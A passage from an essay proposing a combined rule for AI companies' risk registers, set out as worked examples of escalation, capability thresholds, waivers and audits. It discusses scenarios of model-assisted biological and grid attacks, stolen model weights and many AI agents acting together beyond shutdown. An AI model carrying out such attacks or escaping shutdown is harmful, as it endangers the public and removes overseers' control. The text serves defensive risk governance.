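Expected harm is now about $1.1 billion a year, 11 times the figure in the table, although one in 10,000 is the middle of the range. Probabilities above one in 1,000 account for 90 per cent of that expected harm. If staff had ended the range at one in 1,000, expected harm would be about $145 million. Because the upper limit affects the result so much, the register should record who chose it and why.

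Under severity-first escalation with a $1 billion cutoff, entries D, E and F go to a senior executive, unranked, and the other entries stay with their owners.

The company's latest tests show that its model has passed the threshold for cyberattacks but not the one for biological weapons, so the capability rule escalates only E. Entry E should name the threshold it uses, because developers word their thresholds differently. In Jackson and colleagues' list, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person who could use a model to find and exploit valuable software flaws. The threshold of G42, an Emirati company, concerns automated attacks that could do critical damage.

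### Published ways to combine the rules

One such combination is the method of Koessler and colleagues, which uses a limit on risk to help set capability thresholds. Entry D shows why they would not let risk estimates alone settle decisions. A manager who wanted to dismiss that entry would only have to argue that its probability was one in a million instead of one in 10,000.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, sorts risks by the response they need. Harms that are frequent and spread quickly need prompt containment, and harms that build up slowly need monitoring and early adjustment. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the option of human takeover, rollback or shutdown. The remaining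 risks need only routine oversight.

Under this scheme, the company would contain A and B quickly, watch C over time, and test for D and E before a release. For F, it would at least set up a way to shut the agents down, which requires no probability estimate. The company would not have to compare refund advice with a biological attack, but it would still have to choose between D and E, since both need the same kind of response.

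Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, interpret the Act's risk classes as a severity-first approach that also weighs a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own way of measuring risk put their systems in too low a risk class. The Act makes this possible. For example, it lists helping judges interpret the law as a high-risk use, but the provider of such a system can exempt it by deciding that it poses no significant risk of harm.

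### A combined rule

The rule described here uses each of the three rules for a separate purpose. It is new, is not a published standard, and has not been tested in any company.

Under the severity-first rule, an entry goes to a named executive within five working days if its worst credible outcome would cost at least $1 billion, either in one event or from the same cause over five years. The executive then has 20 working days to fund action, accept the risk until a stated date, or pay for better evidence and restrict the activity in the meantime. These deadlines apply even if the entry's likelihood field is blank.

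Capability determines when safeguards are due. Each escalated entry specifies a test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and the safeguards that must be working before the next large training run or release. If the test cannot rule out the capability, the threshold counts as crossed. If no test exists, the entry names the person who must develop one and the due date.

After the company has paid for the compulsory safeguards, it works on the escalated entries in order of expected harm. Low expected harm is not grounds for removing an entry from the executive's list. Entries below the severity line have a separate budget, and their owners also rank them by expected harm.

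| Entry | Who must look | When safeguards are due | Order of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owner | When the owner schedules them | Third on the ordinary list |
| B | Owner | When the owner schedules them | First on the ordinary list |
| C | Owner | When the owner schedules them | Second on the ordinary list |
| D | Executive | When tests show the biological ability or cannot rule it out | Ahead of E at one in 10,000, behind it at one in a million |
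| E | Executive | Before the next training run or release | Behind D at one in 10,000, ahead of it at one in a million |
| F | Executive | Temporary limits now, a test by a set date | Fixed sum, outside the ranking |

The executive should also compare how much expected harm each project would prevent per dollar. Suppose the compulsory safeguards have cut E's yearly chance to one in 250, which leaves $20 million of expected harm, and $5 million remains in the budget. Spending all of it on further security would halve E's remaining risk, preventing $10 million of expected harm, or $2 per dollar. A $4 million programme to detect dangerous biology requests would cut D's risk by 30 per cent. That would prevent $30 million of expected harm, or $7.50 per dollar, if D's chance is one in 10,000, but only 7.5 cents per dollar if it is one in a million.

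The best use of the last $5 million therefore depends on a probability nobody knows. But that probability matters much less than it would under a plain ranking, because E's compulsory safeguards are in place and D remains escalated to the executive whichever figure is right.

F cannot get funding on the basis of expected harm, so the company sets aside a fixed sum to build a simulation that might become a test. Until a test exists, the company can treat F as the FAA treats jammed flight controls. Staff assume the failure has begun and check whether they can stop every agent before the damage becomes serious. If they cannot, the executive limits how many agents may run at once or what they may do without approval.

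The rule also has to specify whether one bad entry can block a release. Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed answer for AI. Some established methods let a company accept a risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. The combined rule does not allow this where safeguards are due. Eliminating A, B and C would save $14.8 million a year, less than a third of E's original expected harm. Even a larger saving would not protect anyone from an attack on the power grid.

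### Scoring the entries above the line

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on scoring. Assessors choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from above one in ten to below one in a trillion. They then use a table to convert the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, instead of multiplying the level numbers.

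Assessors first break a scenario into steps. For entry D, they might put the chance that the model can give decisive help at 10 per cent, the chance that a capable person tries to use it within the year at 1 per cent, and the chance that the attempt then does the full harm at 10 per cent. Each figure assumes that the steps before it have happened:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The steps show what evidence would change the answer. If the model fails a demanding laboratory-planning test and assessors cut the first figure to 1 per cent, D's probability falls to one in 100,000 and its expected harm to $10 million. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this kind of "argument from inability" as grounds for a lower likelihood. They also require assessors to record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption changed.

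When assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest remaining estimate. The summary likewise gives the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, because an average could hide one terrible scenario among nine mild ones. This works well for deciding what an executive should see but poorly for dividing up money, because the highest of ten estimates tends to exceed the highest of three even when the risk is the same. The combined rule therefore uses the highest well-argued estimate for escalation and the mean for ordering work. The workbook that implements the method was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so its results have little or no track record.

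The harm recorded for an entry also depends on whose losses are counted. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses an impact scale that covers harm to individuals, other organisations and society, as well as to the organisation itself. A company that counted only its own losses could never record a loss greater than its own value. If it were worth $20 billion, D's expected harm would drop from $100 million a year to $2 million, barely above the figure for the refund advice.

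*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity could recover from and those it could not. A money figure doesn't show this difference, but a register can show it with one extra column. Even readers who distrust D's probability may agree that the company should act earlier on harm it could not undo.

Staff will have no honest figure for some entries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risks. Researchers have few methods for estimating the probability of catastrophic scenarios or comparing their importance. The register should therefore let staff enter "unknown", with a range if they can defend one and a date for the next attempt at an estimate. The software should sort unknown entries to the top of the escalated list so that someone will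 ask about them.

### Downgrades and waivers

A downgrade lowers an entry's severity or likelihood. A waiver lets work continue even though a safeguard is overdue. Both are sometimes reasonable but easy to abuse just before a launch. The time limits below are starting points for a company to adjust.

| Change | Evidence required | Who approves it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the severity below the line | A limit on the size of the harm that holds even if other safeguards fail | Chief risk officer and an outside reviewer | After a year, or when the limit changes |
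| Lower the likelihood | Two arguments that do not share assumptions, at least one based on a test | Chief risk officer | After six months, or with the next model |
| Waive a safeguard that is due | A written reason, a working temporary protection and a repair date | Chief executive and a board committee | After 30 days, renewable once |

The entry's owner may propose any of these changes but cannot approve them. The chief risk officer's pay should not depend on the launch, and the officer should not report to the person running it. These conditions partly address the worry about risk hacking. A chief executive could still appoint a compliant officer, which is one reason to require outside review before an entry leaves the executive's list.

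Filters and monitoring can justify a lower likelihood but not a lower severity. A cap on the damage each agent can do could lower the severity of F. If no agent can do more than $1 million of damage before it loses its permissions, and the company runs 200 agents, the total cannot exceed $200 million, and the company could move F below the line. Engineers would first have to show that the $1 million limit holds when many agents act together, since that is the failure F describes. The downgrade would lapse once the number of agents reached 1,000, because the possible damage would again be $1 billion.

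When a downgrade expires, the old rating returns automatically unless someone renews the lower one, so the work falls to whoever wants the lower rating. Expiry also suits AI because one model's test results are weak evidence about the next model. Entry D was downgraded to one in 100,000 because a model failed a laboratory-planning test, which a better model might pass.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) applies a similar principle to the tests that developers use to compare AI models. The paper assumes a worst-case likelihood for each way a test could mislead, and lowers that likelihood only if the test's creators have done something to prevent the failure. A risk register could use the same starting point to decide who looks at an entry. This starting point would be a bad guide to spending, because every new and poorly understood entry would look almost certain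 to happen.

Waivers need the shortest time limits. NASA's waiver for the Shuttle's booster joint stayed in force while evidence against it accumulated, and nobody had to sign it again. Under the combined rule, the chief executive and the committee would have to sign a waiver again after 30 days, with any new evidence attached. After 60 days, the work would stop until the safeguard was ready. The 60-day limit is fixed because a waiver that can always be extended soon becomes permanent, though a company may find this harsh when a repair takes 70 days.

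### Keeping the list short

A severity line can escalate far more than three entries. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even when asked to assume that organisations would adopt practical safeguards. If an executive spent two hours a quarter on each one, the reviews would take 192 hours a year, or nearly five working weeks. Reviewing a register that split those risks into detailed scenarios could take the whole year.

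The simplest control is a check before escalation. Whoever proposes an escalation writes out the path from hazard to catastrophe, and someone from another team must find each step credible. "AI disrupts society" would fail this check, but "An intruder copies the model's weights, removes its safety training and uses it to shut down a regional power grid" would probably pass.

Staff should also merge entries that share a route and safeguards, to shorten the list without losing any risk. For example, ten kinds of biological attack that all depend on the model's help with laboratory work can form one entry, as long as the entry's probability covers all ten.

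The remaining control limits how deeply entries are reviewed. Each quarter, the executive discusses the five entries with the most expected harm, plus any that are new, have changed or have no probability estimate. The others get a one-page confirmation once a year. A fixed limit on the number of entries would be simpler, but it would force staff to drop one catastrophe from the register whenever they added another.

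An entry can come off the list when the company gives up the activity or when a downgrade in severity takes effect. A few years without an incident is not a reason to remove it.

### Does it cost too much?

Executive time is a small part of the cost. The larger part comes from safeguards that the capability rule requires even when their cost exceeds their expected benefit. Suppose the safeguards required for E cost $60 million a year and would halve its original one-in-100 chance. They would reduce expected harm by $25 million, so they would not be justified under a plain ranking.

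They would be worth the money if the true chance were above 2.4 per cent:

0.5 × 0.024 × $5 billion = $60 million

Nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of such an attack from a 2.4 per cent one, and the cybercrime figures from Anterola and colleagues are too rough to distinguish them, so paying $60 million is defensible. Safeguards costing $2 billion a year would not be worth it even if the attack happened every other year. At that price, the company should look for a cheaper safeguard or restrict who can use the model. A compulsory rule needs this kind of review when a company sets the threshold, before it knows which product will be late.

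A cheaper version of the rule would require only escalation and base all spending on expected harm. This would avoid some wasteful safeguards, but protection against E would then depend entirely on an estimate that the company has an interest in keeping low.

### Exaggerated severity

Staff might also overstate severity to win attention or money. Suppose C's owner points out that the biased hiring tool could, in an extreme case, lead to $2 billion in lawsuits. That figure is over the line, so C goes to the executive. If the owner keeps the old probability of 0.1, C's expected harm rises to $200 million and C ranks above D.

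The mistake is to pair the worst outcome with the probability of the ordinary one. The 10 per cent chance applies to the $30 million loss. If the $2 billion loss has an annual chance of one in 10,000, it adds only $200,000 to the expected annual loss. The register should therefore list a separate probability for each outcome. Exaggerating an entry's severity can then get it some of the executive's time but little money.

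A few false escalations are acceptable, because each takes a few hours, while a false downgrade could leave a catastrophe without an owner who has the power to stop it. They stop being acceptable if they become routine, because executives will begin to sign without reading. The second reader is there to prevent this, and should record how often later reviews reject the escalations that reader approved.

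### Attention to present harms

A more serious objection, made in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, is that company frameworks concentrate on advanced and sometimes futuristic misuse and so may neglect the hazards of current models, such as discrimination and misinformation. On this view, if a rule sends D, E and F to the top of the company, everyone below will conclude that refund advice and biased hiring are minor.

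The objection applies at least as strongly to probability-weighted ranking. Ranking the original register by expected harm puts D and E above everything likely to happen this year, so a single budget would go to them first. The combined rule prevents this by giving A, B and C their own budget, which the executive cannot move to escalated entries without the board's agreement.

Present harms are also often cheap to fix. If $50,000 of engineering would prevent 90 per cent of the losses from wrong refund advice, it would save $1.62 million a year, or about $32 for every dollar spent. No project for D or E in the earlier example returns nearly as much per dollar. Under this rule, entry A rightly does not have to wait for an executive.

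A separate budget helps less with C. Its $30 million covers compensation and legal costs, but money is a poor measure of the wrong done to people who lose jobs because of their race or sex. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and other harm to human rights are hard to capture even on qualitative scales. The critics are right that a severity line in dollars will leave out some harms that many people consider intolerable. A company can add another line, such as unlawful treatment of more than 10,000 people. C would then reach the executive if the hiring tool screened enough applicants.

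Slow harms can also be catastrophic. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards, and these included environmental damage as well as inequality and unemployment. The combined rule therefore counts harm from one cause over five years as well as harm from one event. But perhaps no single company's model will cause enough unemployment to cross the line, so governments will have to deal with much of that risk.

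The objection rests mainly on what company frameworks leave out, and those omissions do not show where staff spend their time. A company can find out by recording the hours and money spent on entries below the line before and after it adopts the rule. If those amounts fall, the separate budget is not working.

### What an auditor would check

An auditor should start with the downgraded entries, because they show where someone decided a danger mattered less. The register's log should give the old score, the new one, the evidence, the approver and the expiry date. The auditor can compare the dates of the downgrades with the launch calendar. If the company downgraded six entries in a year and five of the changes came in the month before a release, it should explain the timing. For a sample of entries, assessors who have not seen either score should make their own estimates from the evidence.

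The auditor should count the blank likelihood fields and check how long each has been empty. A new blank is an honest admission that the likelihood is unknown, but one that has stayed empty for two years suggests that nobody is trying to estimate it. The auditor should also enter a test row with no probability to see whether the software sorts it to the bottom. A register with no blanks is suspicious too, especially if many catastrophic entries have the same convenient figure.

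The auditor lists the waivers that are in force, those that expired while work continued, and those that the company renewed. Each waiver's file should contain any evidence that arrived after it was signed. The auditor should also test the temporary protection, because the waiver may describe a filter that was never put in place.

The time from escalation to decision is easy to misreport, because an average of completed decisions leaves out entries that are still open. If the executive decided on D after 9 working days and on E after 12, while F has been open for 140, the average is 10.5 days, within the limit of 20. The auditor should therefore count open entries and check whether each decision led to funded work, a dated acceptance or a restriction, since marking an entry "noted" does not count as a decision.

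Capability thresholds need a similar check. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, compared company frameworks from 2025 and found that Anthropic and OpenAI had not clearly linked most of their thresholds to specific tests or numbers. xAI had numbers but had not tied them to particular threats or safeguards. Either gap would make entry E impossible to audit, because the auditor needs to trace the threat to a test, the test result to a decision, and the decision to a safeguard that works.

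The auditor must also check for risks missing from the register. Incident reports, near misses and user complaints should each lead to an entry or a written reason for not making one. There is less outside evidence than there should be. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so the company's own records will often be the best available check on its estimates.

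The company owns those records and, in many cases, also controls the audit. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The board should choose the auditor, and the contract should let the auditor send serious findings to a regulator without the company's permission.
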